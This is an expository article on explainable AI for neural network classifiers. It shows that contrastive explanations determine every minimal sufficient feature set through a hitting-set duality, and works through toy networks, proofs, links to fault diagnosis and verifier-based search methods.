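# Using contrastive explanations to find the alternative feature subsets behind a neural network's prediction

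## Why one prediction can have several sufficient sets of features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as images into "cat" or "dog", or loan applications into "accept" or "reject". Each input consists of features, such as an image's pixels or a form's entries, and the class that the program outputs for an input is its prediction. A neural network is a classifier built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted numbers from the units before it and passes the sum through a non-linear function. In all but the smallest networks, people can't tell the reason for a prediction by looking at the weights. Explainable AI is the field that looks for other ways to connect a prediction with the features behind it.

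The best-known explanation methods return one number per feature, which works poorly when more than one set of features is enough for the prediction. Suppose a network accepts an applicant who has a steady income, savings and a guarantor, but income with either of the other two would have been enough. Three scores can rank the features, but they don't show that savings and a guarantor can replace each other. Listing the sufficient sets, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, does show this. All such sets can be recovered from contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change can overturn the prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the duality that makes this possible in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*.

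### Scores for single features

A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number for its importance to one prediction. To measure what a feature contributes, the method has to represent the input without it, usually by replacing the feature's value with a substitute called the baseline, such as zero, an average or a grey patch. Different baselines can give different attributions for the same function and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this for the function x₁·x₂ at the input (1,1), using Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the function's slopes along a straight line from baseline to input. Each feature gets 1/2 with the baseline (0,0), but with the baseline (1,0) the first gets 0 and the second gets 1.

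Occlusion is the simplest attribution method. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they moved a grey square across a picture and observed the classifier's output. If the output drops when the square covers a region, the network depends on that region. A feature's occlusion score is the output for the full input minus the output after replacing only that feature with the baseline value. Every other feature stays in place, so the method never tests a feature when others are missing.

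LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes many features at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) switch off random selections of words or image patches, run the classifier on each altered input, and give more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. They then fit a linear formula with a limited number of features to the results, and its coefficients are the features' scores. They can fit the formula to the probability of one class or to a yes/no for that class. They warn that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula.

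SHAP rests on Shapley values, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in some order, and note how far the output jumps when feature i arrives. The average jump over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value. If g(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values, and n is the number of features, then

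φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that no other additive scores meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises or preserves its contribution everywhere. Their own version replaces the single baseline with an average over data. The exact sum has exponentially many terms, so in practice SHAP usually approximates it.

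### Sets that keep the prediction

Write κ for the classifier, v for the actual input and c = κ(v) for the prediction. A set of features S is sufficient if holding its members at their actual values keeps the prediction the same, whatever permitted values the other features take. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, writes this as a "for all" condition:

for all permitted inputs x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then κ(x) = c.

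The set of all features always passes this test, and adding a feature to a sufficient set never spoils it. The interesting sets are therefore the ones with nothing to spare. A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set from which no feature can go:

S is sufficient, and for every t in S, the set S without t is not sufficient.

Trying the features one at a time is enough, because if S without t fails, so do all its subsets. A minimal sufficient set is also called an abductive explanation (AXp), a prime implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, note that some authors also use "sufficient reason" for sets that are not minimal, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a set is minimal.

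The number of minimal sufficient sets depends on the input as well as the classifier. Marques-Silva describes a neural network with a single neuron and two binary inputs, which outputs class 1 whenever x₁ or x₂ equals 1. At the input (1,0), the only minimal sufficient set is {1}. At (1,1) there are two, {1} and {2}, because either feature alone guarantees class 1. In a decision tree from the same survey, one input also has a single minimal sufficient set, {3,5}, even though its path tests five features. The other three tests make no difference to the prediction.

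The words "whatever permitted values" make this definition strict, and much of the machine-learning literature uses a weaker one. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) call a subset sufficient when the model gives the same output after everything outside the subset is blanked. One of their examples is a hand-written rule model, not a neural network, that scores a beer review by adding 1 for an amazing appearance, 0.6 for a good smell and −0.6 for a bad taste, with a ceiling of 1. The full review scores 1. It still scores 1 when everything except "amazing" and "appearance" is blanked, so those two words pass their test. But if only "good" is blanked, the score falls to 0.4, so the two words are not sufficient under the "for all" condition. They passed the weaker test because blanking all the other words removed both the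 0.6 and the −0.6, which cancel out.

### Sets that change it

The other kind of set comes from the way people ask "why" in ordinary life. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, lists as its first finding that people ask why P happened rather than some Q they had in mind, not simply why P happened. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. A good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" depends on whether the foil is leaving it closed or turning on the air conditioning.

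A foil also makes the question easier to answer. Citing the six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled an image "beetle" and not "spider", but a full explanation of "beetle" also has to cover eyes, wings and stinger.

Miller moved towards a formal account in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), where he used causal models and looked for the difference between the causes of P and what was missing for Q. Around the same time, two research teams independently defined sufficient sets in logic, one studying Bayesian network classifiers and the other neural networks. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues connected Miller's work with these logical definitions. They quoted his finding and turned the "why not" question into a condition on sets of features.

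In that condition "for all" gives way to "there exists". A set Y is prediction-changing if some permitted new values for its features change the prediction while all other features stay fixed:

there exists a permitted input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

The altered input x is the witness. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a prediction-changing set from which no feature can go:

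Y is prediction-changing, and for every t in Y, the set Y without t is not prediction-changing.

Geibinger and colleagues say that other authors call a contrastive explanation a counterfactual explanation or a necessary reason. Marques-Silva calls a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction a weak contrastive explanation (weak CXp).

The formal definition differs slightly from Miller's because its foil is "any class other than c". Miller reports Lipton's objection to this kind of foil, that explaining why P rather than not-P amounts to listing all the causes of P. Minimality keeps each answer short in the logical definition, but a user who asks "why cat and not dog?" may get a witness that the network classifies as a fox. Requiring κ(x) = d, where d is the desired class, fixes this, and the problem does not arise with only two classes. Geibinger and colleagues object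 that such an explanation gives the change that would bring about the foil Q but not the reason for the actual outcome P. Their framework returns a pair of matching formulas, one for the actual outcome and one for the foil.

### A network with one neuron

A very small network is enough to compare sets with scores. It has four binary inputs and one neuron, and it outputs class 1 when

2·x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0·x₄ − 2.5 > 0

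and class 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1,1,1,1). The left-hand side comes to 1.5, so the prediction is class 1.

Feature 1 contributes 2, and features 2 and 3 contribute 1 each. The total exceeds 2.5 only when feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3 are on, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. The two contrastive explanations are {1}, with the witness (0,1,1,1), and {2,3}, with the witness (1,0,0,1). Although {2,3} is larger than {1}, it is also minimal, because switching off only one of its features leaves the prediction unchanged. Someone who asked only for the contrastive explanation with the fewest features would get {1} and miss features 2 and 3.

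The same pattern occurs in a decision tree that Ignatiev and colleagues take from a textbook. It predicts whether a user will read or skip an item from its length, its thread, its author and the place of reading. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, read at work, the tree predicts "reads". Both {short, new thread} and {short, known author} are minimal sufficient sets for this prediction. The second is sufficient because the tree also predicts "reads" for short follow-ups by known authors. Ignatiev and colleagues read the first set off the tree and call it the only one. The second is easy to overlook because the tree checks the author only for follow-ups, so the path for this item never reaches that check. If x₁ stands for "short", x₂ for "new thread", x₃ for "known author" and x₄ for "at work", the tree and the one-neuron network make the same decision on all sixteen inputs.

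The usual attributions below use a baseline of 0. Occlusion, the Shapley values and the fitted line apply to the decision, which is 1 or 0, while weight times input applies to the sum inside the neuron.

| Feature | Occlusion | Shapley value | Fitted line | Weight × input | Minimal sufficient sets with this feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2 | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | {1,2} |
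| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | {1,3} |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Occlusion gives features 2 and 3 the same score as feature 4, which the network ignores, because it removes only one feature at a time, and removing feature 2 or 3 doesn't change the prediction while the other is present. Removing both changes the prediction to class 0, but a reader of these scores would wrongly conclude that feature 1 alone decided it.

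Shapley values do better because they give features 2 and 3 some credit. Adding feature 4 never changes the decision, so we only need to consider the six orders of the other three. Feature 1 changes the decision whenever it does not come first, which happens in four orders. Feature 2 changes it only in the order 1, 2, 3, and feature 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2. The Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. However, we cannot tell from the equal values of features 2 and 3 whether the network needed both of them or either one.

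LIME's regression would return the fitted line if it weighted all sixteen on/off combinations equally and had no cap on the number of features. Giving nearby inputs more weight, as LIME does, would shift the values somewhat. A cap of two features would force LIME to drop either feature 2 or feature 3, even though the two have identical roles in the network.

A feature's weight times its input is its Shapley value for the sum before the threshold, which follows from Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models. The scores add up to 4, the rise in the sum from −2.5 at the baseline to 1.5 at the input. They describe the sum correctly but don't account for the threshold, which determines which sets are sufficient.

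Camburu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a rule model for the review "Tastes good, refreshing." The model scores the taste at 0.6 if "Tastes" appears with either of the two adjectives. The Shapley values are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which are the one-neuron values times 0.6, and the minimal sufficient subsets are {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. They observe that nobody can tell from the Shapley values alone whether the model needs both adjectives or just one. Many methods for finding sufficient subsets would not help either, because they stop after finding the first.

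### Equal scores, different sets

Most of the scores can stay the same when the sufficient sets change. If we lower the neuron's threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 and keep the weights, the minimal sufficient sets become {1} and {2,3}, and the contrastive explanations become {1,2} and {1,3}. These are the same two collections as before with their roles swapped. Features 2 and 3 used to be substitutes, and now each helps only when the other is present. Yet the Shapley values are still 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, the fitted line's slopes are still 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and weight times input is still 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only the occlusion scores change, to zero for every feature.

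This doesn't make Shapley values wrong. Camburu and colleagues argue that they measure how much features matter on average across reduced versions of the input, while a minimal sufficient subset concerns the input as it stands. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the two kinds of explanation "neighbourhood" and "pointwise". Take a rule model that returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice" and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". On a review with both words, the only minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}, but "good" gets a Shapley value of 0.3 against 0.4 for "nice". The Shapley value of "good" reflects the fact that it would determine the output if "nice" were missing, which the subset doesn't show.

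Lundberg and Lee argued that people's intuitions favour the Shapley answer. They told participants a story about three people who earn money according to the highest score any of them achieves, with scores of 5, 4 and 0, and reported that all participants divided the money 3, 2, 0, as the Shapley rule does. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee don't report the number of participants or the instructions they received. The task was also to divide money fairly, which is the problem Shapley's rule was designed for, so the result is weak evidence about what people want to know when a classifier rejects them.

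Combining several attributions does not solve this problem. An example uses three rules on four binary features, all of which give class 1 at the input (1,1,1,1), again with baseline 0. Neural networks can compute all three. The second and third need one neuron each, and the first needs a hidden layer with one neuron for each pair.

| Rule for class 1 | Shapley values | Occlusion | Minimal sufficient sets | Contrastive explanations |
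|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) | 1/4 each | 0 each | {1,2}, {3,4} | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} |
| x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄ | 1/4 each | 1 each | {1,2,3,4} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| x₁ or x₂ or x₃ or x₄ | 1/4 each | 0 each | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | {1,2,3,4} |

The four features are interchangeable in each rule, so their Shapley values must be equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/4. The first rule has two minimal sufficient sets of size two, and the second has a single one of size four. Occlusion separates those two rules but not the first and third, which have the same eight scores even though the first requires a complete pair of features and the third requires only one feature, which can be any of the four.

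## How contrastive explanations determine the sufficient sets

In each row of the last table, either list of sets can be worked out from the other. The first rule has the contrastive explanations {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}. Only two sets, {1,2} and {3,4}, contain at least one feature from each of these four and no unnecessary features. These are the rule's minimal sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the same method works for every classifier and every input.

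A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is minimal if it has no element to spare, so that dropping any element would make it miss some set. The theorem has two halves:

- The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.
- The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

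Someone who has the full list of contrastive explanations can therefore compute every minimal sufficient set without running the classifier again.

### The proof

A feature set S is not sufficient exactly when some permitted input agrees with the actual input on S but gets a different class. Such an input exists exactly when the features outside S form a prediction-changing set. So S is sufficient if and only if the features outside it do not form a prediction-changing set. The first half of the theorem follows from this equivalence in three steps.

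1. Suppose S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. The witness for Y differs from the actual input only inside Y, so it keeps every feature in S at its actual value and still gets a different class. S is therefore not sufficient. In other words, every sufficient set hits every contrastive explanation.
2. Suppose S is not sufficient. Then the features outside S form a prediction-changing set. Drop features from that set for as long as it stays prediction-changing. The result is a contrastive explanation that lies wholly outside S, so S misses it. In other words, a set that hits every contrastive explanation is sufficient.
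3. By steps 1 and 2, the sufficient sets and the hitting sets are the same collection. The members with no feature to spare are then also the same.

The same reasoning derives the contrastive explanations from the minimal sufficient sets. If a set of features Y shares no feature with some minimal sufficient set, changing the features in Y leaves that sufficient set unchanged, so the prediction stays the same. Conversely, if no change to the features in Y can change the prediction, the features outside Y are sufficient, so they contain a minimal sufficient set that shares no feature with Y. The sets that can change the prediction are therefore the hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, meaning the sets that share at least one feature with each of them, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets.

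The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so the theorem holds for neural networks as well as decision trees. It also holds when features have infinitely many possible values, as long as the number of features is finite. But both kinds of set must be defined over the same permitted inputs, and "changing the prediction" must mean changing it to any other class. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the duality does not cover contrastive explanations that must change the prediction to one chosen class.

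The theorem also depends on the "for all" in the definition of a sufficient set. Some researchers relax this condition and require only that the prediction stays the same with, say, 70% probability when the other features vary at random. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that adding a feature to a set can then lower this probability. For example, suppose a classifier with two binary features gives class 0 only at (1,0), and the input to explain is (1,1). With no feature fixed, three of the four inputs get class 1, so the empty set passes the 70% test. Fixing x₁ at 1 leaves (1,0) and (1,1), and only half of those get class 1, so {1} fails. This can't happen with hitting sets, because a hitting set with an extra element is still a hitting set.

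### Three small checks

The one-neuron network has the contrastive explanations {1} and {2,3}. A hitting set must contain feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}, the same minimal sufficient sets found earlier. By the theorem, the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. This is why the two collections swapped when the threshold was lowered. Once the contrastive explanations became {1,2} and {1,3}, the minimal sufficient sets had to be {1} and {2,3}.

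Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, illustrate their definitions on a neural network with three binary inputs, all set to 1. They show that {1,2} and {3} are minimal sufficient sets and that changing features 2 and 3 together can change the prediction. No other minimal sufficient set exists, because every other set contains one of these two or is a proper subset of {1,2}. The contrastive explanations must therefore be {2,3} and {1,3}, and we can infer {1,3} without running the network again.

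The theorem can also expose mistakes, such as when Ignatiev and colleagues overlooked the set {short, known author} for the reading decision tree. If {short, new thread} were the only minimal sufficient set, "new thread" alone would hit every minimal sufficient set and so be a contrastive explanation. But changing only the thread leaves the prediction at "reads", so there must be another minimal sufficient set that does not contain "new thread".

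### Origins in fault diagnosis

The result goes back to work on finding broken parts in machines. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a logical description of how a system's components normally behave and an observation that contradicts it. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that the observation is possible if all the other components work.

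Reiter's main example is a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has two exclusive-or gates, X₁ and X₂, two and-gates, A₁ and A₂, and an or-gate, O₁. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1, but the circuit outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. The two exclusive-or gates produce the sum digit, so they cannot both be working. The carry digit is also wrong, so X₁, A₂ and O₁ cannot all be working. The minimal conflict sets are therefore {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁}, and their minimal hitting sets are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}. These are the three diagnoses, and Reiter proved that diagnoses are always the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

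Researchers in logic later studied the same pattern in sets of statements that contradict each other, some fixed and others removable. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of removable statements that contradicts the fixed ones, while no smaller group within it does. A minimal correction subset is a group of removable statements whose removal ends the contradiction, while removing only some of them does not. Ignatiev and colleagues turned explanation into this kind of problem by fixing the classifier's rule and the false claim that the class is not c, and treating each feature's actual value as a removable statement.

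| | Fault diagnosis | Contradictory statements | Explaining a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we can give up | "This component works" | A removable statement | "This feature has its actual value" |
| What stays fixed | The system description and the observation | The other statements | The classifier's rule and "the class is not c" |
| Enough for a contradiction | Minimal conflict set | Minimal unsatisfiable subset | Minimal sufficient set |
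| Enough to remove it | Diagnosis | Minimal correction subset | Contrastive explanation |

Reiter's theorem shows how to derive diagnoses from conflict sets, which for a classifier means deriving contrastive explanations from sufficient sets. The reverse is more useful here. Deriving sufficient sets from contrastive explanations also requires the fact that, if no set in a collection contains another, taking the minimal hitting sets twice returns the original collection. Translating diagnosis into classifier terms also lets existing programs for listing minimal correction subsets list contrastive explanations with small changes.

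### An earlier result about all inputs at once

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), published a year before the theorem above, proves a similar-sounding result that does not concern any particular input. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that forces a given class on every input that has those values, and a counterexample as a minimal set that forces some other class. It proves that any explanation and any counterexample require different values for at least one feature. To get an adversarial example, an input close to the original that the model classifies differently, the paper takes the counterexample closest to the original and fills in the remaining features from the original.

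The one-neuron network shows how the 2019 and 2020 results differ. In the 2019 sense, its explanations for class 1 are {x₁=1, x₂=1} and {x₁=1, x₃=1}, and its counterexamples are {x₁=0} and {x₂=0, x₃=0}. These are the same for every input. At the input (1,1,1,1), they happen to use the same features as the minimal sufficient sets and contrastive explanations for that prediction. At (1,1,0,1), however, the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}, and the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2}. The 2020 theorem concerns these sets for a single prediction.

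### Necessary and relevant features

A bank may want to know whether an applicant's nationality appears in any minimal sufficient set, or whether every such set includes a feature that should be unimportant. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) connects these questions to two notions from the logic of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to what would explain it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. The duality lets the bank answer both questions from contrastive explanations.

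A feature i is necessary if and only if {i} is a contrastive explanation. If {i} is a contrastive explanation, every sufficient set must intersect it and so contains i. Conversely, if i belongs to every minimal sufficient set, then {i} intersects all of them, and it is minimal because the empty set intersects none.

We can therefore test whether a feature is necessary by varying it alone and keeping the others fixed. For a binary feature, this takes one run of the network. It is the same as testing whether occlusion changes the decision when the baseline is the feature's other value, which is why occlusion picked out feature 1 of the one-neuron network. A pixel has many possible values and occlusion tries only one of them, so a necessary pixel can have an occlusion score of zero.

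Necessary features seem to be common in small networks. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons on each of 21 tabular datasets. They computed one contrastive explanation for each of 3,755 predictions. The median size was 1 and the mean about 2.1, so at least half of the explanations consisted of a single, necessary feature. The minimal sufficient sets for the same networks were much larger, with a median of 15 features and a mean of 19.7. These tests let features take any value in their range, and fewer single features could change a prediction if the range were narrower.

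Similarly, a feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to some contrastive explanation. Suppose a minimal sufficient set S contains feature i. Removing i makes S insufficient, so the remaining set misses some contrastive explanation Y. S itself hits Y, so i must be in Y. Swapping the two kinds of set in this argument proves the converse. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a single pass through the complete list of either kind of set is enough to identify the relevant features.

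One contrastive explanation can thus prove that an attribution has missed a feature. Occlusion gave features 2 and 3 of the one-neuron network a score of zero, but the contrastive explanation {2,3}, with its witness (1,0,0,1), proves that each belongs to some minimal sufficient set, even if we haven't found that set.

The witness alone does not prove that a feature is relevant. The input (1,0,0,0) also gets class 0, so {2,3,4} is prediction-changing, but the network ignores feature 4. To show that a feature i in a prediction-changing set Y is relevant, we also have to show that Y without i is not prediction-changing. Then every contrastive explanation inside Y contains i. For a neural network, this means proving that no change to the other features in Y changes the prediction, which is harder than finding a change that does. Proving that a feature is irrelevant is harder still, because a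 list of contrastive explanations proves it only if the list is complete.

A feature that is irrelevant to the current prediction can still matter when another feature changes. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs class 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. At the input (1,0,0), the class is 0, the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}, and feature 1 is irrelevant. But switching x₂ to 1 changes the class only if x₁ stays at 1. Someone who wants to act on the explanation {2} needs to know this, so the 2026 paper's method also returns the features that must stay fixed for the change to work.

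### Ten sets or 1,024

The list of contrastive explanations and the list of minimal sufficient sets can differ greatly in length. Suppose there are 20 binary features in ten pairs, all set to 1, and a rule that gives class 1 if every pair has at least one feature switched on. The only minimal way to change the prediction is to switch off both features of some pair, so there are 10 contrastive explanations. A minimal sufficient set contains one feature from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets.

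If the rule instead gives class 1 when at least one pair is completely on, the numbers are reversed. Any complete pair is then sufficient, and we have to switch off one feature in each of the ten pairs to change the prediction.

| Rule for class 1 | Contrastive explanations | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄) and … and (x₁₉ or x₂₀) | 10 sets of 2 features | 1,024 sets of 10 features |
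| (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) or … or (x₁₉ and x₂₀) | 1,024 sets of 10 features | 10 sets of 2 features |

A neural network with ten hidden neurons, one for each pair, can compute either rule. With a baseline of 0, every feature has a Shapley value of 1/20 and an occlusion score of 0 under both rules. But to guarantee the prediction, we have to hold ten features fixed under the first rule and only two under the second.

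When the list of contrastive explanations is shorter than the list of minimal sufficient sets, we can often use it without writing out the longer list. We can see immediately from the ten pairs in the first rule that every feature is relevant, that none is necessary, and that each minimal sufficient set has ten features. Someone who listed the minimal sufficient sets directly would have to go through many of them before seeing the pattern.

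Real models have produced less extreme numbers. The published version of *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) lists all the contrastive explanations and minimal sufficient sets for predictions by boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. On all six datasets, the average prediction had slightly more contrastive explanations than minimal sufficient sets, but the contrastive explanations were smaller. On German credit data, for example, there were on average 66.8 contrastive explanations with 3.6 features each and 59.2 minimal sufficient sets with 7.5 features each. The experiment did not include neural networks.

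### What an incomplete list can prove

Finding every contrastive explanation of a neural network's prediction is often infeasible, and a hitting set of a partial list may not be sufficient. Suppose we have found only the contrastive explanation {1} of the one-neuron network. The minimal hitting set of this list is {1}, but it is not sufficient, because the network gives class 0 at (1,0,0,1). A verifier therefore has to check any hitting set of a partial list. If the check fails, the verifier returns an altered input from which we can obtain a contrastive explanation missing from the list. Enumeration methods use these inputs to extend the list.

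A partial list of contrastive explanations does give a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set. Every sufficient set hits all the contrastive explanations, so it has at least as many features as the smallest hitting set of the ones we have found. If we have found three of the ten pairs in the first rule above, we know that every sufficient set has at least three features, although the true minimum is ten. Finding more contrastive explanations can raise the bound but never lower it. The bound also holds if the list includes prediction-changing sets that are not minimal, since a sufficient set has to hit those too.

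This bound is useful because the smallest sufficient set is hard to find. Bassan and colleagues report that, for neural networks, finding a smallest contrastive explanation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Finding a smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which researchers believe is harder still. A single altered input can confirm that a set is prediction-changing, but confirming that a set is sufficient requires showing that the prediction stays the same for every permitted input.

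Bassan and Katz used the bound on two neural networks that classify 28 × 28 pixel images, one of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each network had hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. One part of their program shrinks a sufficient set pixel by pixel, and its current size is an upper bound on the smallest sufficient set. The other part looks for contrastive explanations with one pixel, which they call contrastive singletons, and then for contrastive pairs that contain no singleton. Their lower bound is

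number of singletons + size of the smallest set of pixels that hits every pair.

The two numbers can be added because a sufficient set must contain all the singletons, and none of these pixels appears in a pair. Computing the second number is the minimum vertex cover problem. If we draw each pixel as a point and each pair as a line between two points, we need to choose the fewest points so that every line ends at one or more of them. For the one-neuron network, the singleton {1} and the pair {2,3} give 1 + 1 = 2, which is the exact size of its smallest sufficient sets.

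Single-pixel contrastive explanations are quick to find, because there are only 784 pixels to try and the verifier varies only one at a time. There are 306,936 possible pairs, and each check takes longer. In the digit experiments, the lower bound rose steeply at first, then more slowly once the program reached the pairs.

The singletons and pairs also speed up the other half of the program. It can keep every singleton without testing it, and once it has released one pixel of a pair, it must keep the other, which also needs no test.

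Bassan and Katz tested 100 images for each network, with a limit of one hour per image. For digits, the sufficient sets they found were on average 1.61 times as large as the lower bound. For clothing, the ratio was 1.19 in the main text and 1.23 in the appendix. If these lower bounds are valid, the sets were not far from the smallest possible. The bounds may not be valid, because they computed the vertex cover with a fast method whose answer can be up to twice the true minimum. The ratios are guaranteed only if they halved that answer before using it as a lower bound.

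The experiments also used the images on which the networks were least confident. A small change is more likely to alter an uncertain prediction, so when a network is confident, singletons and pairs may be rarer and the bound weaker.

Grouping neighbouring pixels made the program much faster but loosened the bound. The program finished all of the digit images within the hour when it worked with groups, compared with only 16% when it worked with single pixels. But the resulting sets were on average 5.13 times as large as the lower bound on the size of the smallest set of pixels, partly because keeping a group means keeping all of its pixels.

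### The same duality inside a network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a version of the duality for a network's internal parts. Sufficient sets are replaced by circuits, which are groups of neurons or filters that reproduce the whole network's output closely enough while the other parts take substitute values. Contrastive explanations are replaced by blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest hitting set of all blocking sets is a smallest working circuit, provided that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Input features meet the corresponding condition automatically, but circuits may not. In a toy example from the paper, one part alone computes the right output, and adding a second part makes the output wrong. Hadad and colleagues therefore identify conditions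 on the allowed inputs and substitute values under which added parts do no harm. In their experiments on image networks, they searched for blocking sets of up to three parts, which gave a lower bound on circuit size. Some of the circuits they found matched this bound, which proves that those circuits were as small as possible.

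## How one contrastive explanation is found in a neural network

A full list of contrastive explanations determines every minimal sufficient set, but finding even one in a neural network requires a search. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of features, and the features in each set can take a huge number of new values, so researchers can't try them all. They instead use a verifier, a program that either finds an input in a given region that changes the prediction or proves that none exists.

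Early programs could compute explanations with proofs only for networks with a few tens of neurons. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) then showed that a tool that searches for adversarial examples can also find minimal sufficient sets if it can hold chosen features fixed. Many teams were already improving such tools to check how easily small disturbances fool a network. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the same algorithms find contrastive explanations, because both tasks look for a minimal set with a property that always remains when features are added.

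### Free everything, then fix what you can

For each call to the verifier, we choose which features are free and fix the others at their actual values. The verifier then searches for values of the free features that change the predicted class. In most of the studies below, each free feature can move only a small distance from its actual value, so the results apply only to changes within that distance.

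The simplest search has five steps:

1. Free all features and ask for a witness. If the verifier proves that there is none, the prediction has no contrastive explanation.
2. Take the features in which the witness differs from the actual input. These form a prediction-changing set.
3. Fix one feature of this set at its actual value and ask again, with the rest of the set still free.
4. If the verifier finds a new witness, leave the feature fixed. If it proves that there is none, free the feature again and keep it.
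5. Go on until every feature in the set has had its turn.

The features still free at the end form a contrastive explanation. One pass over the features is enough because if varying a set of features cannot change the prediction unless feature t also varies, varying only some of those features cannot change it without t either.

The one-neuron network gives class 1 when 2·x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exceeds 2.5, and it ignores x₄. Suppose the first witness for the input (1,1,1,1) is (0,0,0,0), so all four features start free. When we fix feature 1, the verifier still finds the witness (1,0,0,1), so feature 1 stays fixed. If we also fix feature 2, the sum cannot fall below 3 and the class cannot change, so feature 2 must stay free. The same is true of feature 3. We can fix feature 4 because the network ignores it, which leaves {2,3} as the contrastive explanation. Going through the features in the order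 4, 3, 2, 1 gives {1} instead, so the order determines which contrastive explanation we find.

Huang and Marques-Silva search for a minimal sufficient set in the opposite direction. They start with every feature fixed and free one at a time, fixing it again if a witness turns up. With m features, either search takes about m calls.

### From neurons to constraints

The verifiers in these studies mostly handle networks of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). It is active if z ≥ 0, and then outputs z, or inactive if z < 0, and then outputs 0. Both cases are linear. Once we assume a case for every ReLU, the whole network computes a linear function, and a witness is a solution to a list of linear conditions:

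- each fixed feature has its actual value,
- each free feature lies in its permitted range,
- each ReLU is in the case we assumed,
- some other class scores higher than the predicted one.

Standard solvers handle such a list quickly. They can also take all the cases in one problem if we add a switch a, equal to 0 or 1, for each ReLU. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then the ReLU's output y satisfies

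y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

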